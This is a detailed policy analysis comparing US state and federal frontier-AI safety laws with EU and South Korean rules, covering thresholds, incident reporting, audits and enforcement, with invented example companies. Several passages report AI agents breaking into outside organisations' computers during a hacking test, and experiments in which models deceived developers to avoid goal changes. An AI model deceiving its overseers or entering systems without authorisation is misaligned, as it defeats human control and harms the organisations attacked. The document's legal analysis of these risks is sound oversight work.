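The table classifies four companies on 1 January 2027. Revenue and spending are totals for the preceding 36 months and include affiliates. To apply California's test, the example assumes that half of each total fell in calendar year 2026.

| Company | Compute of its largest model | Revenue, 2024–2026 | Revenue, 2026 alone | AI development spending, 2024–2026 | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
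|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | $10 million | $4 billion | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | $150 million | $3 billion | Frontier developer, not large | Large |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | $60 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | Large | Very large |
| D | 8 × 10^25 | $10 billion | $5 billion | $12 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

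Company D earns and spends enough for the top federal tier, but it doesn't qualify because it has never trained or begun to train a frontier model. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than 1% of what it has already spent on AI, even at the high end of the ideal rental price. It could be below the threshold because it found a way to make smaller models work better, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5, or because it wanted to avoid the law. In either case, its models might be among the best in the world.

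Company A avoids the heavier duties under both laws because it sells little. It spent more on AI than company B and used the same amount of compute, but only B would need a safety framework and a yearly audit under the federal bill. New York's original test would probably have covered A as well, since a company with a $4 billion AI budget would almost certainly have spent more than $100 million on computing.

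The federal revenue test of $50 million does very little for small companies, because the requirement to have spent $1 billion already exempts them. It removes from the large tier only developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI and sell almost nothing, such as A. Congress could drop the revenue test from this tier without affecting start-ups with ordinary budgets. The Foundation for American Innovation's proposal to accept either high revenue or high spending would not cover A, because it concerns the top tier and A has spent well under $10 billion.

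Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test would cover all four companies, because each spent more than $1 billion in 2026. If Congress wanted to keep the compute threshold, it could define a frontier developer as any company that meets either that threshold or the spending test. This would bring in company D and still cover a company that trained an unusually large model on a small budget.

### Counting the money

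Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities, investors or both. AI development spending is a new category. The FRONTIER Act defines it as amounts paid or incurred for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them. A developer that buys chips therefore can't avoid the test by spreading their cost over several years on its books.

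The officials who run the registry may still have to decide how much of a developer's costs count as development spending. Suppose a developer pays $1.6 billion for chips and $250 million for research salaries over 36 months. If it uses the chips half the time for research and half for serving customers, its development spending is $800 million plus $250 million, or $1.05 billion, which meets the spending test. If it attributes 60% of the chips' time to customers, the total falls to $890 million, which does not meet the test. The bill has no rule for dividing shared costs, though the officials would probably need one.

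*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can leave out much of their work if the rules count only the run that produced the final model or exclude abandoned versions. A spending test would include this work, because a failed experiment costs money even if nothing from it reaches the finished model. It would also count the cost of running one model to generate training data for another, which the federal compute threshold may miss.

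Counting security and evaluation spending toward the total means that a company could become a large developer by taking precautions. For example, a company that has spent $990 million on training would cross the threshold if it went ahead with a $20 million security project. Few companies will be that close to the threshold for long, and a sensible one would not leave its models unprotected to avoid the cost of an audit. But the threshold is supposed to measure how much AI a company is building, so Congress has no reason to count precautions toward it and could leave them out.

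### The difficulty with capability

A capability-based rule would deal with the danger directly. It would cover a ten-person company whose model could guide a novice through making a bioweapon, but might exempt a giant model that could only produce films. The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend instead on compute, revenue and spending. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) describes the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) is more accurate in saying that requirements vary with the developer's size.

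The drafters had good reason not to base coverage on capability alone. No one knows whether a model has a dangerous ability until someone tests it. If only covered developers must test their models, no one is required to run the tests that would show who is covered. If every developer must test, every start-up and university laboratory has to pay for expert evaluations of bioweapons and hacking skills, most of which will find nothing.

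Letting developers decide when to test would reward them for not testing. Suppose a test costs $1 million, and a positive result would require $50 million of safeguards and delay. For a company that cares only about its costs under the law, the test can only raise them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because most public knowledge of dangerous capabilities still comes from the developers' own research.

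A rule triggered by a finished model's test results would also take effect too late to require protection during training, when dangerous abilities probably emerge. Those abilities are hardest to measure at that stage, and a thief could already copy the weights. Researchers also disagree about what some results mean. Experiments have found models deceiving their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but it is unclear how well this predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider extra duties for a developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability, if legislators wrote the rule cautiously.

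The Trump administration's testing arrangement under Executive Order 14409 covers models with strong enough cyber capabilities. But the government needs access to an unreleased closed model to find out whether it qualifies, and the developer can refuse.

### Can OpenAI have both?

In September, OpenAI asked for national rules based on capability, and Lehane also wanted them to bind only a few laboratories with ample resources. He therefore seems to want coverage to depend on both capability and money. His request builds on a blueprint for federal regulation that the company had published on 2 June, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

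The two requests fit together if money decides which companies must test and the results decide what those companies must do next. A company that spent more than $1 billion a year would have to test every major model for dangerous abilities. If it found none, it would report the results and carry on. If it found that a model could help with a cyberattack on a power grid, it would need stronger security and perhaps limits on who could use the model. Because the duty to test would depend on spending, a company could not avoid the law by choosing not to test. This approach is consistent with Lehane's request that obligations be "proportionate to capabilities and risks."

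American frontier laws already have a version of this second step. California requires large developers to set thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, test their models against those thresholds, and describe their precautions. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has similar requirements. Each company writes its own thresholds, although under the federal bill officials would set minimum requirements for them. Lehane wants common tests, which would make it harder for a company to choose an easy standard.

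The requests conflict when a small company builds a dangerous model. A consistently capability-based rule would give a developer with 30 employees the same safety duties as OpenAI if its model could design a pathogen. Lehane would exempt start-ups and small developers "operating nowhere near the frontier", which assumes that they won't have such a model. But in the same statement he predicts that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. If he is right, a law limited to a few rich laboratories will become less capability-based over time, unless officials can add smaller developers when their models prove dangerous.

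### How Europe combines the tests

The European Union has given its officials that power. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. DLA Piper (2025), comparing the Act with California's law, notes that this is a tenth of the American figure. In the United States, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model by definition, so its developer can't argue otherwise.

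A European provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can include evidence that its model is an exception and does not pose a systemic risk. For example, the developer of a large video generator might try this if the model could not write code or give scientific advice. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

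The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as test results, the size and quality of the training data, and how many people and businesses use the model. A provider must wait at least six months after designation before asking for a new assessment. The power to designate models individually lets officials deal with a small but dangerous model without lowering the threshold for everyone else.

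All four invented companies would be above the European threshold, regardless of revenue, if they offered their largest models in the EU. This includes company D, whose model used eight times the necessary compute. The drawback of the lower threshold is that more developers have to notify, and more of them will have models that turn out to be harmless. The Commission has reduced the burden on companies that adapt someone else's model. Its July 2025 guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes used more than about a third of the original training compute. A similar rule in the FRONTIER Act would prevent a start-up from becoming a frontier developer after a few days of fine-tuning.

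The European duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At company C's 2026 revenue, the maximum would be $900 million. Providers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, so outsiders can see which ones are covered.

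South Korea uses compute more simply. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a threshold of 10^26 operations, set by government decree. Developers of systems above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Administrative fines under the Act go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

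### Who can change the thresholds?

Any threshold will eventually be wrong, so the power to revise it matters nearly as much as the starting figure.

| Law | Who can change the threshold | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, due from 1 January 2027 | Either |
| New York RAISE Act | The legislature, with possible recommendations in a yearly report from 2028 | Either |
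| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature, with possible recommendations in a yearly report from 2029 | Either |
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by regulation | Up only |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by a delegated act that the Parliament or Council can block | Either |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The government, by amending its decree | Either |

California's review could make federal and state coverage more alike. The Department of Technology must recommend definitions that match any adopted in federal law, as far as the purposes of the state's statute allow. It must also aim for coverage tests that a company can apply before it begins training, which favours compute and the previous year's revenue over measures that depend on a finished model.

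Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the federal thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them alone. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level best suited to covering developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaving out the rest. But the same section allows only increases, so the two provisions would conflict if the Under Secretary concluded that a lower threshold, such as 3 × 10^25, was best.

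There are good reasons to allow increases in the thresholds. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. Many may be routine by then. Inflation also lowers a fixed dollar threshold in real terms. At 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $744 million buys today. Limiting reductions in the thresholds also reassures small companies that an official won't extend the law to them without a vote in Congress.

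The bill's money tests already give small companies most of that protection. A company that can train a 10^26 model cheaply in 2030 would have only the lightest duties unless it also met the revenue and spending tests. The main danger from falling costs is that the law could miss capable models. As training methods improve, developers could match today's 10^26 models with far less compute, and neither a new model's compute nor its developer's budget would necessarily bring it under the law.

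Raising the threshold would widen that gap, while lowering it would cover the cheap dangerous model along with many harmless ones of the same size. A European-style power to designate a particular model or developer would be more precise than either change, and Congress could require published test results and allow a court appeal before the heavier duties applied. Officials would still have to find the model first, but under the July bill they could not impose a safety framework on its developer even after finding it.

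## What do the state laws require, and how much do they differ?

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois impose mostly the same duties. In all three states, a large developer must publish a safety framework, describe each new model and report serious incidents. The main differences are that Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, that New York and Illinois give developers less time to report an incident than California does, and that New York's regulator can add requirements.

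### From SB 1047 to the present laws

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists its requirements, which included a way to shut models down, extensive testing before and after launch, and incident reports within 72 hours. The bill would also have exposed developers to new liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it amid fears that it would damage California's position in AI.

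SB 53, the law he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement and lets each large developer choose its own tests and safeguards, which it must then publish and follow. Brookings describes this approach as starting with transparency to gather evidence for future rules. The legislature found, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough or did so consistently. SB 53 therefore turns the better companies' existing practice into a legal duty, which made it easier to pass than SB 1047.

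New York narrowed its law too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with California's law.

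Illinois then adopted what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. Its legislature passed SB 315 on 29 May, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

### The shared requirements

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer also has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Companies can include this information in the model card (a technical description of a new model)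 that most of them already publish.

Only large developers must have a safety framework. It covers the same ten topics in each state, including the capability level at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at that level, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from the developer's own use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

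None of the laws sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. A developer could comply by promising little and keeping that promise. It could also weaken a strong framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. The law requires a company to explain such a change publicly, which may embarrass it, but the explanation doesn't have to convince anyone.

California and New York word their framework requirements slightly differently, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's amended RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). A framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy all three states.

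Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

A large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the regulator has to agree to it. Since most of the agent incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training and testing models, these summaries may be more useful than the public reports on finished models.

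| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | Published, reviewed yearly | Published, reviewed yearly | Published, reviewed yearly |
| Report on each new model | At or before release | At or before release | At or before release; risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
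| Incident with imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years, with a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, with a share of the regulator's costs |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
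| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Source | AGORA; Goodwin | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |

The Illinois act sets no separate start date for incident reports or model reports. Under the state's general rule, a bill that passes before June takes effect the following January, so those duties probably begin on 1 January 2027 as well. But the risk summaries that large developers add to their model reports depend on assessments under the framework, and Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028.

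### The Illinois audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out Illinois's audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of documents that the public gets with redactions, although the developer can restrict reading to its premises or forbid note-taking.

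The auditor then reports on whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material departures and the developer's reasons for them, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The audit requirement addresses a weakness of the California and New York laws, under which the public learns mainly what the developer chooses to disclose. An auditor could find, for example, that a company promised to test every model for help with bioweapons but skipped the test for two of them. But the audit checks compliance with the company's own framework. If the framework called for a single easy test and the company ran it, the auditor could criticise the internal controls but would have to accept that the company had followed its framework.

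The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has some reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. But the report is published with the lead auditor's signature, which gives the firm a reason to be careful.

### Registration, whistleblowers and penalties

From January 2027, a large developer will have to file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. A private company must name anyone who owns 5% or more of it. Both states will publish lists of the developers that file, which should remove some of the uncertainty about which companies frontier laws cover. Registration requires a company to file the statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs, but neither statute makes registration depend on a model's safety.

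The New York office can also make rules. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as what a developer has to provide after a critical safety incident. The three states' requirements could therefore diverge without any legislature voting on a change.

California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the state's act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter, they must share the complaints with their officers and directors, except those whom a complaint accuses.

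These protections don't cover engineers who find problems outside their own jobs, though general whistleblower laws may. California gives covered employees stronger remedies than Illinois's act does. In California, once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can also award legal fees. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general law.

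The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that barely qualifies as large, and about 0.003% of the $30 billion that the invented company C earned in 2026. A court might impose several fines if a company missed several reports, but a leading developer would probably worry more about the publicity. In New York and Illinois, a company that doesn't register can owe another $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

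The civil penalties in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers, though smaller ones must also publish basic model reports and disclose critical safety incidents. The hypothetical company B, which no state would class as large, could conceal a fatal incident without being fined under any of the three acts, although other laws might still apply. A legislature could fix this by fining any frontier developer that fails to report, since a company that trains such a model has the money to file a report.

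### A theft of model weights

Suppose a large frontier developer based in California also operates its model in New York and Illinois. On 6 March 2028, when all the duties are in force, its security staff discover that intruders have copied the model's weights, but nobody has been hurt.

A developer whose model weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft to any of the three states if nobody has been hurt, because each law counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This is a serious gap because a warning would be most useful in the weeks after a theft, when the police could look for the thieves and likely targets could strengthen their defences. By the time somebody is injured, the weights may be on computers all over the world.

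The developer still has some obligations. It can't make a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it could be fined for a press release falsely claiming that its weights were safe. It would also be in violation if it had neglected security measures it promised in its framework. If it had promised there to tell the authorities about any theft, it would have to do so, but a developer could avoid that obligation by leaving the promise out.

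At 9 a.m. on 2 May, the company learns that the thieves have used the model to disable a hospital's computers and that a patient was injured as a result. The theft now appears to qualify in all three states, though a lawyer might argue that the injury resulted from the attack on the hospital and not from the theft. The table shows the deadlines if the company accepts that it has to report.

| Recipient | Deadline | Law |
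|---|---|---|
| A suitable authority, such as the FBI, if more lives are in imminent danger | 9 a.m., 3 May | All three |
| Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m., 5 May | RAISE Act |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 9 a.m., 5 May | SB 315 |
| Illinois Attorney General | 9 a.m., 5 May | SB 315 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | 17 May | SB 53 |

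The reports would be almost the same. Each state asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short and plain statement of what happened. The reporting forms must also record whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of a model. The developer could write one page and send it to all four state offices by the morning of 5 May. Each law would let it file an amended report if it learned more later.

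One call to the FBI could probably meet the 24-hour rule in every state, because each law accepts any authority that suits the incident. It is less clear that the call would replace the written reports, so a cautious company would also file them.

The deadlines start at different points. California counts 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A company that spent three weeks confirming how the hospital attack happened might still be on time in California but would be late in the other two states. The stricter rule seems better, since a company could otherwise delay a report by prolonging its investigation.

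The duties in this example don't conflict. A developer that meets the shortest deadline meets all of them, and sending the same page to four offices takes hours. Afterwards the developer may have to answer questions from three states, each with its own officials and lawyers, which could take much longer.

All three states keep the reports out of public records. Officials may share them with other parts of government, but none of the acts requires the developer or the state to tell a hospital attacked with a stolen model whose model it was. In September, OpenAI proposed prompt written notice to affected organisations, which would fill part of this gap, at least when a developer's own model breaks into their systems.

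The states also provide a way to avoid duplicate reports. California's and New York's regulators can accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict, although New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal rule must also require independent audits as demanding as the state's. Congress has not passed a law that would qualify.

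### The routine work

Outside an emergency, the overlap between the laws mostly adds paperwork. From 2028, a large developer covered by all three could publish a single framework on its website, and one report for each model. It would send each quarterly summary to three agencies, making 12 filings a year from four documents. It would renew its registration every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, and hire one auditor. It would pay only once for the expensive parts, which are the tests, the security and the audit.

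Officials could still apply the laws in conflicting ways. If California accepted a redaction as necessary for cybersecurity and New York rejected it, the company would have to publish the passage to satisfy New York, and people in California could read it too. The state with the strictest view of disclosure would in effect decide for all of them. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which removes one possible clash.

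California and Illinois have both tried to avoid the same problem within their own borders by limiting local regulation. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois General Assembly reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### California's laws on assessors and auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on third-party AI auditors. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) quotes his call for "sustained action from every level of government".

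SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an AI auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency has to consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, can assess an AI system's risks and are independent of the companies they examine. A verification organization can charge a developer the market rate, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The agency also has to write procedures for suspending an organization, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse in its own cybersecurity.

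The law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. An early version of the bill gave them a strong incentive, as the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption. They also dropped a later plan for a new state commission on AI safety and gave the work to the existing agency. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide the case.

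The presumption would have encouraged companies to submit to checks, but also to seek out the most lenient certifier. Without it, the system is safer for victims, but developers have less reason to take part.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The March draft described in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* required auditors to enrol with the state, prohibited conflicts of interest and provided for reports of misconduct.

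California is setting standards for auditors, although it does not require frontier developers to have an audit. Illinois does require one but has no system for approving auditors. An Illinois auditor must have "demonstrated competence", and approval in California would be a convenient way to show it. But California's deadline for publishing its criteria is the same day that the Illinois audit duty begins, so developers may have to choose their first Illinois auditors before California has approved anyone.

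### Bills in other states

Legislators have introduced frontier bills in other states, including Massachusetts, Michigan and Utah, but none of these three had a frontier law by early December 2026. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who criticised a federal block on state laws, introduced Utah's House Bill 286. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, including plans to protect children. The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not cover child protection. Utah's legislature meets again in January. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would require yearly audits, as Illinois does. The legislative terms in Michigan and Massachusetts end around the new year, so supporters there will have to reintroduce their bills.

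### What the laws have done so far

Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to have had any effect. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers to publish frameworks on their own websites. The state doesn't have to keep a list of these frameworks, and there is no official count of how many companies have complied. Even with a complete list, it would be hard to tell what the law changed, because the leading companies published safety plans before they had to.

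No public record shows how many critical safety incidents developers have reported to California. The reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services only begins its yearly summaries, which will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names, on 1 January 2027. The attorney general will start a similar summary of whistleblower reports on the same date. Illinois's first summary is not due until 2029.

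The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how few incidents the law may cover. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes such behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, but the exclusion might not apply here because OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. If the agents did deceive OpenAI in this way, and their model was above the compute threshold, the report was due by about 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Whether OpenAI filed one is not public.

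The law almost certainly did not cover Anthropic's unfinished visa applications. So the state's first summary could list no incidents, even though agents from at least two developers broke into other organisations' computers during the year it covers.

There is also no public record of an investigation, lawsuit or penalty under SB 53. The attorney general could investigate without announcing it, but he can collect a penalty only by suing, and a lawsuit would normally become public. The absence of cases after eleven months might mean that companies are complying, or that the state can't easily detect violations because SB 53 doesn't provide it with an auditor's report.

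## What would the leading federal bill require, and who could stop a model?

The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government yearly reports from outside auditors and the power to stop a model, neither of which California's law provides. Capitol Releases reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July version by far the best AI safety bill introduced in any jurisdiction, though he also saw flaws in it. Under the text before the U.S. House, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, receive reports and license assessors. The commerce secretary would appoint this official but keep the power to stop a model.

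### What each tier has to do

A developer's duties would grow with its revenue and its spending on AI, and each tier would keep the duties of the tier below.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large | Very large | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model | Yes | Yes | Yes | On enactment |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | When the reporting system opens, within 180 days |
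| Report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes | Yes | When the reporting system opens, within 180 days |
| Safety framework, yearly audit and registration | No | Yes | Yes | One year after enactment |
| Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization | No | No | Yes | One year after the first such organization with room for a client gets its licence |

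Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

The bill counts four events as critical safety incidents: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Only the second requires actual damage, so the bill would close the gap in the state laws over stolen weights. In the example of the theft discovered on 6 March 2028, the federal report would be due on 9 March, almost two months before any of the three states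 would require one.

The bill does not define "loss of control", so developers could dispute what it means. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If that was a loss of control, and the model was above the compute threshold, a federal report would have been due on 23 July. But OpenAI had designed the test to make its models attempt advanced attacks, so it could have argued that the agents were doing what it asked, but in the wrong place. Congress could avoid this argument by defining the term to include any case in which an agent enters a system without its developer's authorisation.

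A large developer would have to comply with its safety framework as well as publish it, so violating the framework would break federal law. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which no state does. How much these minimums add would depend on the regulations, which could merely require a company to have some test of its models' bioweapons skill or could specify how hard the test must be.

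The federal bill restricts false statements less than the state laws do. Its general ban covers only the reports that developers publish with their models, and only statements they know to be inaccurate. A company that exaggerated its security in a press release might violate California's law but not this part of the federal bill. The federal bill is stricter about redactions, because developers would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of each document they redacted before publishing.

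Each violation of the reporting or framework rules could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. The penalty would also apply to smaller frontier developers, which the three states cannot fine under their frontier laws. Company A, the invented laboratory with a $4 billion AI budget and almost no revenue, could owe $30 million for hiding a critical safety incident for 30 days after the deadline. Operating without registration would cost a large developer $10,000 a day.

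### Audits and assessments

The bill requires large developers to have an auditor check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Very large developers must also have an assessor judge whether their frameworks, and everything else they do about catastrophic risk, are good enough.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to give every new model a written quiz of 100 questions about dangerous viruses, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60 correctly. A new model scores 55, and the company releases it. The auditor would find that the company had followed its plan. The assessor might recommend a practical test, because a model can fail a written quiz and still guide a novice through laboratory work by looking at photographs of the experiment.

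An assessor would get access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would look at how the developer used its models internally as well as what it sold. The assessor would have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not persuade the assessor to soften it before officials read it.

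The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the recommendations, and the assessor would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send officials a summary with the assessor's opinion and publish a redacted version of the report. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the assessor would have seven days to file a supplement.

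These provisions do not clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. The penalties apply to failing to hire an assessor, denying it access, or missing a report, but not to inadequate safeguards. The Under Secretary would have to write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears in a list of rules about licensing assessors, so a court might decide that it applies only to assessors. A company could receive a highly critical report, reply that it disagreed, and continue as before unless the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

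Publication would still put pressure on the company. If a model later helped someone attack a hospital, a report showing that the developer had ignored a warning about that weakness would be strong evidence in a lawsuit. But Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the use of private verifiers, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The simplest way would be to let the Under Secretary order a specific correction and fine a developer that missed the deadline, with a right of appeal.

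The assessments would also start late. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first suitable assessor got its licence on 1 December 2027, very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire an assessor. The first regular report might not arrive until June 2029, 27 months after the bill became law.

### Can anyone weigh the benefits against the risk?

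Assessors would judge a developer by whether it achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. The natural way to apply this definition is to multiply the probability of each disaster by the harm it would cause, add up the results, and compare the total with the expected benefits.

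The table gives the highest yearly probability of a disaster that this would allow, which is the probability at which the benefits would equal the expected loss. The probabilities are for an assessor who values each death at $13 million, close to the figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, and ignores every other kind of harm.

| Deaths in the disaster | Cost | Benefits of $20 billion a year | Benefits of $200 billion a year |
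|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.3 billion | Passes even if the disaster is certain | Passes even if the disaster is certain |
| 10,000 | $130 billion | 15% | Passes even if the disaster is certain |
| 10 million | $130 trillion | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 650 |

Read as arithmetic, the definition would permit a model that was certain to kill 100 people a year, though no sane assessor would approve it. On that reading, the more money a model makes for its customers, the more danger it could impose on everyone else.

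The bill also compares the model's total benefits with its total remaining risk, but it is often more useful to compare the cost of one more safeguard with the harm it would prevent. For example, a $10 million security measure might cut a model's expected losses from $1 billion to $100 million. If the model is worth $20 billion a year, it would meet the standard without the measure, so the developer could leave the measure out. Congress could instead require any safeguard that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. American courts often reason this way when deciding whether someone was negligent.

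For the largest disasters, an assessor would have to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance, and nobody can do that reliably today. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have clinical trials that show how often a side effect occurs, while there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. Khan found that the main requirements in OpenAI's June blueprint, including outside audits and tests for severe risks, depended on methods that did not yet exist. Developers would also lack these methods under the FRONTIER Act.

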